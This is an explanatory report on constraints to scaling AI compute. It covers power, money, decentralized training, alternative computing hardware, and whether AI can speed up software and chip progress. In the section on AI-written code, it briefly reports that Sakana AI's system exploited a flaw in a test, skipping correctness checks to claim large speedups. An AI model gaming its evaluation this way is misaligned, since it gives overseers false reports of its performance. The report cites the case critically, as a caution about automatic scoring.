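If no single place can supply enough electricity, a developer can connect several datacentres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of 23 sites near underused gas power plants in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, which would do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

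The example model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token. The critical batch size would be about 1.1 billion tokens by Bergsma and colleagues' estimate, so training would take 1.8 million steps of nearly five seconds each. The sites use data parallelism and exchange adjustments after every step. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers takes another 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, training would take less than 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacentres.

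Developers have tried this only on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two datacentres 1,000 kilometres apart. Mark Russinovich, technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, expects the sites would have to be fairly close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. Epoch AI's calculation suggests that distance itself isn't the obstacle, but a dedicated network across several states would need many permits and add points of failure.

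#### Exchanging results less often

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, needs much less network capacity between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends out the changes to its parameters. The sites average these changes, and a second training algorithm uses the average to update the shared model. Exchanging results every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the total traffic by a factor of 100. A later version divides the model into pieces and sends the changes to each piece at a different time, so the traffic doesn't come in bursts.

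In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) also removed the need for sites to wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data. Not having to wait matters in large clusters because chips fail often. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

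They simulated such failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

| 1.2 million simulated chips | Ordinary data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cluster time spent on useful work | 58% | 88% |
| Average score on text tests | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Average score on image tests | 59.4 | 58.6 |

The new method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. If that reduction held for Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, the required bandwidth would fall from 6 petabits to 60 terabits per second. Douillard and colleagues also mixed two generations of Google's TPUs in one run without slowing the faster ones, so older chips could remain useful for longer.

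The evidence covers models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the experiments used thousands of real chips, not millions. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), however, reports training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, 357 times faster than with ordinary exchanges and with negligible harm to the model. At 1 gigabit per second, sending all the parameters once at 16 bits takes almost half an hour. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) points out that most studies compare how well models predict text, but seldom how they perform after further training for particular tasks. Douillard and colleagues have since reported no harm to later training, but again only for small models.

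Low-communication training could in principle also combine computers that belong to many people. Epoch AI estimates that training over the public internet is growing about 20-fold a year, but doubts that the organisers of such training will gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

### Which limit comes first

**Electricity.** Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint on single sites. If the power needed by the largest site doubles every year from the 300 megawatts of Colossus in March 2025, it will reach 9.6 gigawatts in March 2030, about 12 times the average consumption of the city of San Diego. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) suggests that the largest sites are keeping up with this trend so far. Epoch counts only the power for computing hardware, so the last column of the table adds the 20% that Epoch usually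 allows for cooling and other losses at sites run by large cloud companies.

| Date | Trend from Colossus (MW) | Largest site | Computing hardware (MW) | With cooling (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 950 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 1,240 |
| Mid-2028 | 2,700 | Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), planned | 2,263 | 2,720 |
| March 2030 | 9,600 | None in Epoch's list of planned sites | – | – |

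xAI's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of computing hardware. With the 40% allowance that Epoch uses for other companies, it would draw more in total than New Carlisle. These are estimates of capacity, and Epoch expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become more efficient. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

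Connecting a large datacentre to the grid can take longer than building it. The largest datacentres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months. Companies shorten the wait by generating power on site, usually from gas. But in October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI datacentre with more than one gigawatt of off-grid generation. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt site would need new lines or its own power plants.

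Epoch AI's multi-site study disputes that any of this will slow AI much. It cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to datacentres that agree to use less power for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. Developers could spread a training run over sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues also expect companies to do this, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much delay it will cause. Both expect companies to first build the largest single sites they can.

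**Money.** Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, 84% more than in 2024. Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 to $700 billion for 2026, and after the companies' first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned spending at about $725 billion. If the trend found by Pilz and colleagues continues, the leading system of 2030 would cost $200 billion for hardware and $90 billion for the building, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. That may be too low, since OpenAI's Stargate programme has about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of over $400 billion, or about $57 billion per gigawatt.

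The four companies could afford one such system on their 2026 budgets. But if their total spending grew by 1.9× a year, as the cost of the leading system has, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, over a quarter of current US GDP. Spending growth will therefore probably slow by then, even if the companies find enough electricity.

The 3.7 million chips in the 10-gigawatt example would need about 30 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, one of the three main makers of this memory, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Micron has said that HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory, takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less silicon for the memory in phones and laptops. Building more factories takes years, and packaging capacity for the chips is also scarce.

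## Could a different physical way of computing take over?

A datacentre short of electricity can do more computing only if each operation takes less energy. Several kinds of hardware might achieve this by using currents, light or heat for arithmetic that ordinary chips do with digital switches. None has yet run a large AI model more efficiently than a good GPU. Analogue chips that calculate inside their own memory look the most promising, because they also avoid moving the model's parameters. Light will probably be more useful for carrying data between chips than for arithmetic, and quantum computers suit different problems.

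### Why a 100-fold gain can shrink to 10%

Most of these devices reduce the energy needed for multiplication, which is only part of a computer's energy use. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts one switch of a modern transistor at 30 to 50 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule). A digital multiply-add takes thousands of switches, so it uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules. The paper gives 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for a whole GPU system, because moving data adds so much. Nvidia's B300 GPU uses about 0.5 picojoules per multiply-add at its peak, but in Exstill's test the same chip used 96 picojoules per multiply-add when generating text for 16 users.

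Suppose a digital system uses 10 picojoules per multiply-add, of which the arithmetic takes 2. A new device does the arithmetic with a hundredth of the energy, but its signals are voltages or light levels, while the rest of the system uses bits. Converting the signals in both directions takes 1 picojoule.

| Energy per multiply-add (picojoules) | Digital chip | New device, parameters in separate memory | New device that stores the parameters |
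|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fetching parameters | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Other data and control | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conversion | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9.02 | 3.02 |
| Gain | – | 1.1× | 3.3× |

*The values are assumptions chosen for illustration.*

Amdahl's law applies to energy as well as time. Cutting the energy used for arithmetic to zero would save only another 0.02 picojoules, whereas storing the parameters inside the device saves 6 picojoules.

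Larger devices need fewer conversions per multiplication. A grid that multiplies n inputs by an n-by-n table of parameters does n² multiplications but only about 2n conversions. However, each output of a larger grid adds up more products, so the converter needs more precision to read it accurately.

### Analogue in-memory computing

An analogue in-memory chip has a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing. The device's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it, represents one parameter. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. Each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in a column add up by themselves:

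I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + … + G_nj V_n.

With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the column carries 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamperes. All the columns in the grid do this at once. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* explains that the parameters never have to move. Conductance can't be negative, so chips typically use separate devices for positive and negative parameters and subtract the two currents.

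The technique already works for small language models. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (Nature Communications), Mackin and Rasch fitted ALBERT, a transformer, on a single chip. ALBERT uses the same parameters in all 12 of its layers, so the chip had to hold only 7.1 million of them, in 28.3 million devices. The analog version's average score on seven language tests was 1.8% below the ordinary digital version's. IBM had earlier spread a speech-recognition model with 45 million parameters over five chips. Those chips lacked the digital processors and SRAM that a product would need, according to *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*.

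Until recently, such chips held too few parameters per square millimetre for large models. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from IBM and the memory maker Micron, describes a prototype that bonds a logic chip to 3D flash. This type of memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, stacks its cells in many layers. The prototype holds 4.8 million parameters per square millimetre, compared with 66,000 for an earlier phase-change chip. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need about 17 chips of the largest printable size at the new density, and about 1,200 at the old one.

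They tested it with an image-recognition network of 11 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the chip labelled 95.96% correctly, against 96.39% for the same network in software. With 100 categories, the gap was wider, with 76.57% correct on the chip and 79.8% in software. The chip did the multiplications for the parameters it held, and a conventional computer did the rest.

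The prototype performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule, or about 0.48 picojoules per multiply-add. A whole B300 is roughly as efficient at its peak, but the prototype's figure covers only one test circuit, and its results are only as precise as those of 3- to 4-bit parameters. Making its "14 nm" logic with a newer process would improve its efficiency. For now, any advantage over a GPU has to come from not fetching parameters. That advantage shrinks when many users share a GPU, because each fetch then serves several of them.

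Conversion takes up space as well as energy. The prototype's memory cells cover about 0.25 mm², while its converters, input circuits and control logic need 5 mm². *Memristor-based adaptive analog-to-digital conversion for efficient and accurate compute-in-memory* (Hong, Du and colleagues, 2025) also describes converters as a severe limit on the technology, and proposes building them from adjustable resistors so that the steps between output levels can match the values that actually occur.

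Large language models raise two further difficulties. The first is that existing models are too sensitive to analogue noise. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) reports that unmodified language models perform worse on such hardware than 4-bit digital versions do, so developers have to retrain models to tolerate the noise. The second is attention, which multiplies by values that the model has only just calculated. The prototype's flash memory has to be erased in blocks and programmed device by device, which is far too slow for data that changes with every token. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention circuit that uses gain cells, which store charge and are quick to rewrite. These cells introduce their own errors, so models have to be adapted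 to them too.

Manufacturing looks like less of an obstacle. Factories already make flash in enormous quantities, and bonding whole wafers together is a mature process. The prototype, however, used a custom flash wafer and individually bonded chips. Software is less developed. A compiler has to assign each part of a model to the analogue grid or to digital processors, and determine how precise that part must be. *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025) describes a European project that plans to build such tools.

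### Photonic computing

Light can multiply an input by a parameter too. The brightness of a beam represents the input, and a modulator represents the parameter by letting through a set fraction of the light. If a beam with brightness 0.8 passes through a modulator set to 0.5, it comes out with brightness 0.4. A detector then adds up the light from several beams. The light crosses the chip almost instantly and doesn't have to charge long wires, so the delay hardly depends on the size of the grid.

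Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues built a complete system of this kind, with nine inputs and three outputs, and describe it in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026). It accepts models from PyTorch, the most common AI programming library. A single multiplication is off by about 19% on average. Averaging four repetitions cuts the error to 11%, but further averaging can't bring it below about 3%, mainly because the modulators are never set perfectly. With four repetitions, the system recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits but only 72.0% of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger networks lose more accuracy because their sums have to be split into many small pieces, and the systematic errors in the pieces add up.

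Its energy efficiency is very low. Meyer and colleagues project that it would draw 2.5 watts, mostly for converters and amplifiers, which gives 0.022 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H200 is rated at 5.65 trillion with sparsity and half that without. A larger grid would be more efficient, for the reason given earlier. At the same power per input and output, a square photonic grid would need about 590 inputs and 590 outputs to match the H200 without sparsity.

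Companies have built larger photonic processors. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes two that appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's processor has four 128-by-128 grids and ran the image model ResNet and the language model BERT. It does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or 0.82 trillion per joule, compared with 2.25 trillion per joule for a B200 at its peak. Lightelligence's processor has a 64-by-64 grid. Its developers claim that it solves one kind of optimisation problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems.

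Both companies used standard chip-manufacturing methods, but photonic parts are large. One of Lightmatter's grids occupies 349 mm² and holds 16,384 parameters, about 47 per square millimetre. To run the 70-billion-parameter model once, the processor would have to replace all the parameters in its four grids more than a million times, so it would still spend time and energy fetching them. Temperature also affects the parts, and extra circuits have to stabilise each of roughly a million photonic components.

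Lightmatter acknowledges in *A New Kind of Computer* that moving data would still limit efficiency even if computation used almost no energy. The company claims accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital systems, but it now concentrates on optical links between chips. These links help directly with data movement and don't require light to do precise arithmetic.

Microsoft has instead tried to avoid most of the conversions between analogue and digital. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine in which light does the multiplications and analogue electronics do the other steps. The signal passes through both in a loop, about once every 20 nanoseconds, until it stops changing, and the machine converts it to digital form only at the end. The loop also corrects some noise, because each pass pulls the signal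 back towards the same final value.

This works only for models whose answer is such a settled value, and most current language models don't work that way. The machine has 16 light sources and holds 256 parameters, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small models in turn. In a test on handwritten digits, a digital layer with about 12,500 parameters first reduced each image to 16 numbers. Kalinin and colleagues project that a future machine with 100 million parameters would perform 500 trillion operations per joule, over 100 times the efficiency of a GPU. This figure is a design target for a machine about 400,000 times as large as the one they built.

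### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells communicate. In an ordinary neural network, every unit calculates a new value each time the network runs. In a spiking network, each unit keeps a running total, v, that slowly leaks away:

new v = λ × v + sum of the parameters on inputs that have just fired,

where λ is slightly below 1. When v passes a threshold, the unit sends out a brief pulse and starts again. An input either fires or doesn't, so the chip only has to add parameters, not multiply them. If 2% of the inputs fire at each step, it does about 2% of the additions. Most neuromorphic chips also spread small memories among the processing units, so data travels shorter distances.

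Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, list Intel's Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule and SpiNNaker2, which is already on sale, at 6.4 trillion. They give Nvidia's H100 a figure of 5.65 trillion, which includes sparsity. About 117 Loihi 2 chips would match the H100's peak speed on 264 watts instead of 700. But these are ratings for chips that work in very different ways, not measurements of energy used on the same task, and the 264 watts leaves out the links between the Loihi 2 chips.

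Mamaluy and colleagues point out that digital neuromorphic chips use the same kind of transistors as GPUs. The neuromorphic chips' savings therefore come from skipping work and moving less data, and depend on the task. A camera that sends only changed pixels produces few signals, so it suits these chips. Researchers have used Loihi to steer a small drone from such signals and SpiNNaker to recognise routes through vegetation. Transformers, by contrast, mostly do dense matrix multiplications, which give a chip few inputs to skip.

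Training is another obstacle. Developers normally train a network by working out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the result, but in a spiking network a tiny change usually either makes no difference to a pulse or makes it appear or vanish. They can approximate the missing information, but spiking networks remain harder to train and their software is less mature. Most neuromorphic chips therefore run models trained elsewhere. Katti and colleagues consider racks of neuromorphic chips beside GPUs unlikely in the near term and see sensors and robots as the best market.

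### The energy figures side by side

| Hardware | Parameters it holds | Trillion operations per joule | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash prototype (Narayanan and colleagues) | 24 million | 4.2 | Measured on one test circuit |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65,536 | 0.82 | Developer's figures, 16-bit |
| Photonic prototype (Meyer and colleagues) | 27 | 0.022 | Projected power |
| Microsoft's optical computer (Kalinin and colleagues) | 256 | 500 | Projected for 100 million parameters |
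| Loihi 2 | – | 15 | Chip rating |
| Nvidia B200 | Over 100 billion | 4.5 | Peak rating, 8-bit without sparsity |

The B200 is the only chip in the table that could hold the 70-billion-parameter model. The most useful missing evidence is a test that runs a language model with several billion parameters on one of these alternatives, measures the energy used by the whole machine, and compares accuracy with a 4-bit version on a GPU. Analogue flash is the closest to such a test because its density is no longer the main obstacle. Even a successful result would at first apply only to inference, because training rewrites every parameter at every step and needs more precision.

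### Reversible, superconducting and thermodynamic hardware

**Reversible computing** replaces gates such as AND with ones that lose no information, so it avoids the erasure that the Landauer limit applies to. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, which stay unchanged. A reversible computer can copy its final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate bits to their starting values without erasing information.

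The circuit must also recover the energy in its wires instead of turning it into heat. It does this by raising and lowering the voltage gradually. If charging a wire takes a time t, much longer than its natural charging time τ, the loss is roughly

energy lost = (τ/t) × C V².

Switching 100 times as slowly cuts the energy loss to about 1%. But it then takes many more circuits to do the same work in the same time, and leakage wastes energy for longer. Ordinary chips still use tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit per switch, so for now recovering energy matters more than getting below the limit.

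In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (Muehlhauser, 2014), DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, said he knew of nobody with funding for reversible computing. He expected a demonstration below the limit within a few years, but no wide use by 2030. He also pointed out that engineers would need new design tools and a different set of basic logic gates. Nobody has yet shown a reversible chip running a useful AI model, so we can't compare its accuracy or system energy with a GPU's.

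**Superconducting circuits** carry current without resistance and can switch with very little energy. DeBenedictis mentioned one that already operated near the Landauer limit. But most have to stay at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Moving one joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature takes at least 74 joules of work, and real refrigerators need several times more. Dense superconducting memory is also hard to make, which is a serious drawback for AI models with billions of parameters.

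**Thermodynamic computers** use the random jitter that heat causes in a circuit. Digital chips use energy to generate random numbers, while these circuits settle into random states whose probabilities depend on how the designer connects their parts. This could suit AI models that produce images or text by drawing random samples. So far the hardware consists of small prototypes, and larger claims about its efficiency are based on simulations.

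### Why quantum computers are not AI accelerators

A quantum computer stores data in qubits. A group of n qubits can be in a combination of 2ⁿ states, and one operation can change the weights of all of them. Reading the qubits gives only one of those states, so they aren't equivalent to 2ⁿ ordinary processors. A quantum algorithm has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel out before the qubits are read. Researchers know how to get a very large benefit this way for some problems, such as factoring numbers and simulating molecules.

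For many other problems, the known benefit of quantum computing is much smaller. Finding one item among N unsorted possibilities takes an ordinary computer N/2 checks on average, while Grover's quantum algorithm takes about 0.79 × √N. But quantum operations are slow, because qubits make frequent errors and correcting them takes many extra qubits and steps. Suppose one check takes 1,000 operations, a quantum computer takes 10 microseconds per operation, and a GPU does 10 trillion operations a second. The quantum computer is then faster than the GPU only on searches that take it at least two weeks. Against 1,000 GPUs, which can easily divide the search among them, that minimum rises to about 39 years.

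Running a neural network is an even worse fit for a quantum computer, which has to load billions of parameters before it can use them. At 10 microseconds each, loading 70 billion one after another would take eight days, whereas a B200 reads them in 8.75 milliseconds. Each run also yields so few bits that reading out a long list of results takes many runs. A quantum algorithm's advantage can also disappear when somebody finds a better ordinary algorithm, as Ewin Tang did for product recommendations in 2018. Lightmatter, admittedly a competitor, notes that quantum algorithms provably better than ordinary ones are hard to find.

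Current quantum machines also make too many errors. Kalinin and colleagues cite quantum hardware that succeeded 40 to 60% of the time on small problems about settling financial transactions, while their optical computer always succeeded. After simplification, these problems had only eight variables, so an ordinary computer can also solve them easily.

For quantum computers to compete seriously with GPUs, researchers would first have to find an algorithm that trains or runs useful AI models with much more than a square-root speedup, even after counting the time to load the data and read the answer. An error-corrected machine would then have to run that algorithm on a model people use, and finish sooner or use less energy than well-programmed GPUs, counting the energy for cooling and error correction. More qubits or a record on a specially chosen problem would not be enough.

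## Can AI itself speed up these substitutes?

AI systems already help engineers write faster code and improve parts of chips. The gains are largest where nobody had tuned the software carefully and a computer can check each result. They are usually small in systems that experts have already tuned. Better software can take effect within days, while new chips and factories take years, so AI will probably speed up software progress first. It is unclear whether that progress could keep accelerating without more chips, because the estimates are close to the threshold for sustained acceleration and leave out important limits.

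### Searching for faster programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs by trial and error. An engineer gives it a working program, a description of the goal and an evaluator, a second program that scores results. Language models then propose changes. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the system compiles and scores each new version, then starts the next round from the best correct ones.

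The table gives results from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and, for the payments company Klarna, *AlphaEvolve* (2026). A kernel is a routine that runs on an accelerator.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of tasks in Google's datacentres | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| A matrix multiplication kernel for Google's Gemini models | 23% faster |
| Gemini training as a whole, thanks to that kernel | 1% less time |
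| A FlashAttention kernel on GPUs | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Training of one of Klarna's largest transformers | Twice as fast |

The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1% because the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that time. At the threefold yearly rate that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated, ordinary research lowers the compute required by 1% about every three days. Klarna gained much more, possibly because its code was less well tuned. The Gemini and Klarna figures come from the companies involved, and Google has a commercial interest in AlphaEvolve, which it offers to its cloud customers.

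The time saved for engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. But someone still has to state the problem correctly. The mathematicians and other experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

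### How good AI-written training code has become

Anthropic reports much faster progress on a test in which its models speed up code that trains a small AI model. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic ran the test itself, and the test covers a single task.

Large training runs can't gain nearly as much from better code. If the calculation stays the same, code can be made 52 times faster only if it originally used less than 2% of the chip's peak speed. Large runs already reach about 40% of their chips' 16-bit peak.

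Automatic scoring can also reward the wrong thing. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made GPU code 10 to 100 times faster. The company later acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the test, which in some cases let it skip the check for correct answers.

Results from 2026 on a wider range of tasks are mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published alongside their models. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

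### A separate program for each kind of problem

AI can also make specialised software cheap enough for small groups of users. The best evidence concerns satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Engineers turn many tasks, including checking circuits and choosing compatible software packages, into such formulas and usually solve them with a general-purpose program.

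In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write new solvers for each of 189 families of formulas. The agent could use 80% of the formulas in a family, and the researchers tested its solvers on the rest. A run cost $37 and took an hour and a half on average.

For each family, Green and colleagues compared the best new solver with the best of four recent competition winners. The new solver did better in 64% of families. Its score, which combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas, was 12 times better on average, or 5 times better once they included the time to check the answers.

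The agent did this mostly by applying known methods to structure that general solvers do not use. In one family of problems, the task is to decide whether a set of rooks fits on a chessboard under certain rules. The agent's solver for this family detects the chessboard structure and proves that there are too many rooks for the rows, without searching through arrangements.

SAT suits this approach because a separate, formally verified program can check every answer, so users don't have to trust the agent's code. One solver lost minus signs when it read extremely long lines, and the checker rejected its answer. But proofs can take so long to verify that checking erases a solver's gains. In one family, a solver that was 917 times better without checking was more than three times worse with it.

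The benefit also shrank in practice. Green and colleagues put specialised solvers into five real systems, and the solvers beat the existing tools on new problems in only two of them. In simulations, writing a new solver became the best choice for most families only when there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve.

Still, $37 is far less than the $80 million that Thompson and Spanuth gave for designing a specialised chip. Some users who need too few chips to justify a custom design could get specialised software instead, as long as a computer can measure its performance and check its output.

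### AI in chip design

AlphaEvolve has also made small changes to Google's chips. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. After engineers verified that the circuit still worked, Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. By 2026, Google DeepMind was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. The system also took two days instead of months to find better rules for deciding which data to remove from a cache. Google hasn't said how much faster or more efficient these changes make a whole chip.

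Google's earlier system, AlphaChip, has caused a long dispute. It arranges a chip's large blocks, such as memories, so that the wires between them are short. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in less than six hours.

In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method. They found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, usually did better. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team hadn't first trained the system on other chips and had used much less computing power. *Nature* later added a clarification to the paper. Google says it has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPUs.

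Google's use of the system is evidence that it works well enough for real chips, but not that it outperforms the best existing tools. Independent researchers would have to test each method on the same chips, with the same amount of computation, to settle that. They can't do this with Google's chips because the designs are secret.

### Three feedback loops

If AI improves the technology it depends on, the next AI systems can improve that technology further. In 2025 researchers at Forethought distinguished three such feedback loops, which differ mainly in how soon an improvement takes effect.

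| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and code | Days to months |
| Chip technology | The design and manufacturing of chips | Two to three years for a new design |
| Chip production | The number of chips that factories can make | Three years or more for a new factory |

AI could shorten some of these delays. Suppose a chip needs 24 months for design and 6 for manufacturing and testing. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the total would fall from 30 months to 8.4, a speedup of only about 3.6 times, because manufacturing and testing would still take 6 months. Physical work limits the speedup even more for new factories, which have to be built and equipped. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024.

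The chip production loop also works through revenue, which AI companies can spend on more chips. This is already happening, but public opposition can slow it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US datacentre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

Within a year or two, only the software loop could speed up greatly, and the supply of chips would hardly change. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI can keep improving software with a nearly fixed amount of compute.

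### Can AI researchers make up for scarce compute?

AI research takes thinking and experiments. AI systems could greatly increase the amount of thinking, but experiments need compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

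A common formula for research output R, with equal weights for compute K and labour L, is

R = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then raises L to 100 while K stays the same. With σ = 0.5, the formula becomes

R = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98.

A hundred times as much labour therefore only doubles the output of research. The table shows other cases.

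| Elasticity, σ | Output with 10× the labour | Output with 100× the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

*Compute stays fixed. The values for σ = 1 and σ = 0 are limits of the formula.*

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this response gives σ = 2.58, so AI labour could readily replace compute.

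However, models also became much larger, which made testing a new method at full scale more expensive. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. This version gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. If this is right, more AI researchers would add almost nothing without more compute for large experiments.

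The data can't show which version is correct. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when it changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

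In 2025, Forethought's Tom Davidson answered the compute-bottleneck objection by arguing that researchers with more time to think can choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones, and that some kinds of progress need few large experiments. He also argued that training runs had grown as fast as the supply of compute over the previous decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments companies could run hadn't grown, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed. He added that estimates of σ from ordinary industries don't cover anything close to a hundredfold increase in labour.

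The argument from history is the most persuasive of these. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much algorithmic progress appears only at larger scales, then growing training runs helped produce the steady progress that Davidson attributes to researchers. Still, a large acceleration is possible even if compute and research labour are complements. With σ = 0.83, compute would eventually limit research, but only after output had risen 32-fold.

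Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but note that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents instead of human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the compute.

### Could the software loop sustain itself?

An acceleration in AI progress is self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in compute or human staff. This is hard to achieve because each improvement in algorithms tends to take more research than the last, so better AI has to increase research output by enough to make up for that.

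Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI must raise research productivity for the loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, to sustain itself. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so each threefold improvement in algorithms took a threefold increase in research. Such an improvement raises AI capability by about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. To sustain the loop, those 7 points must triple research productivity, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

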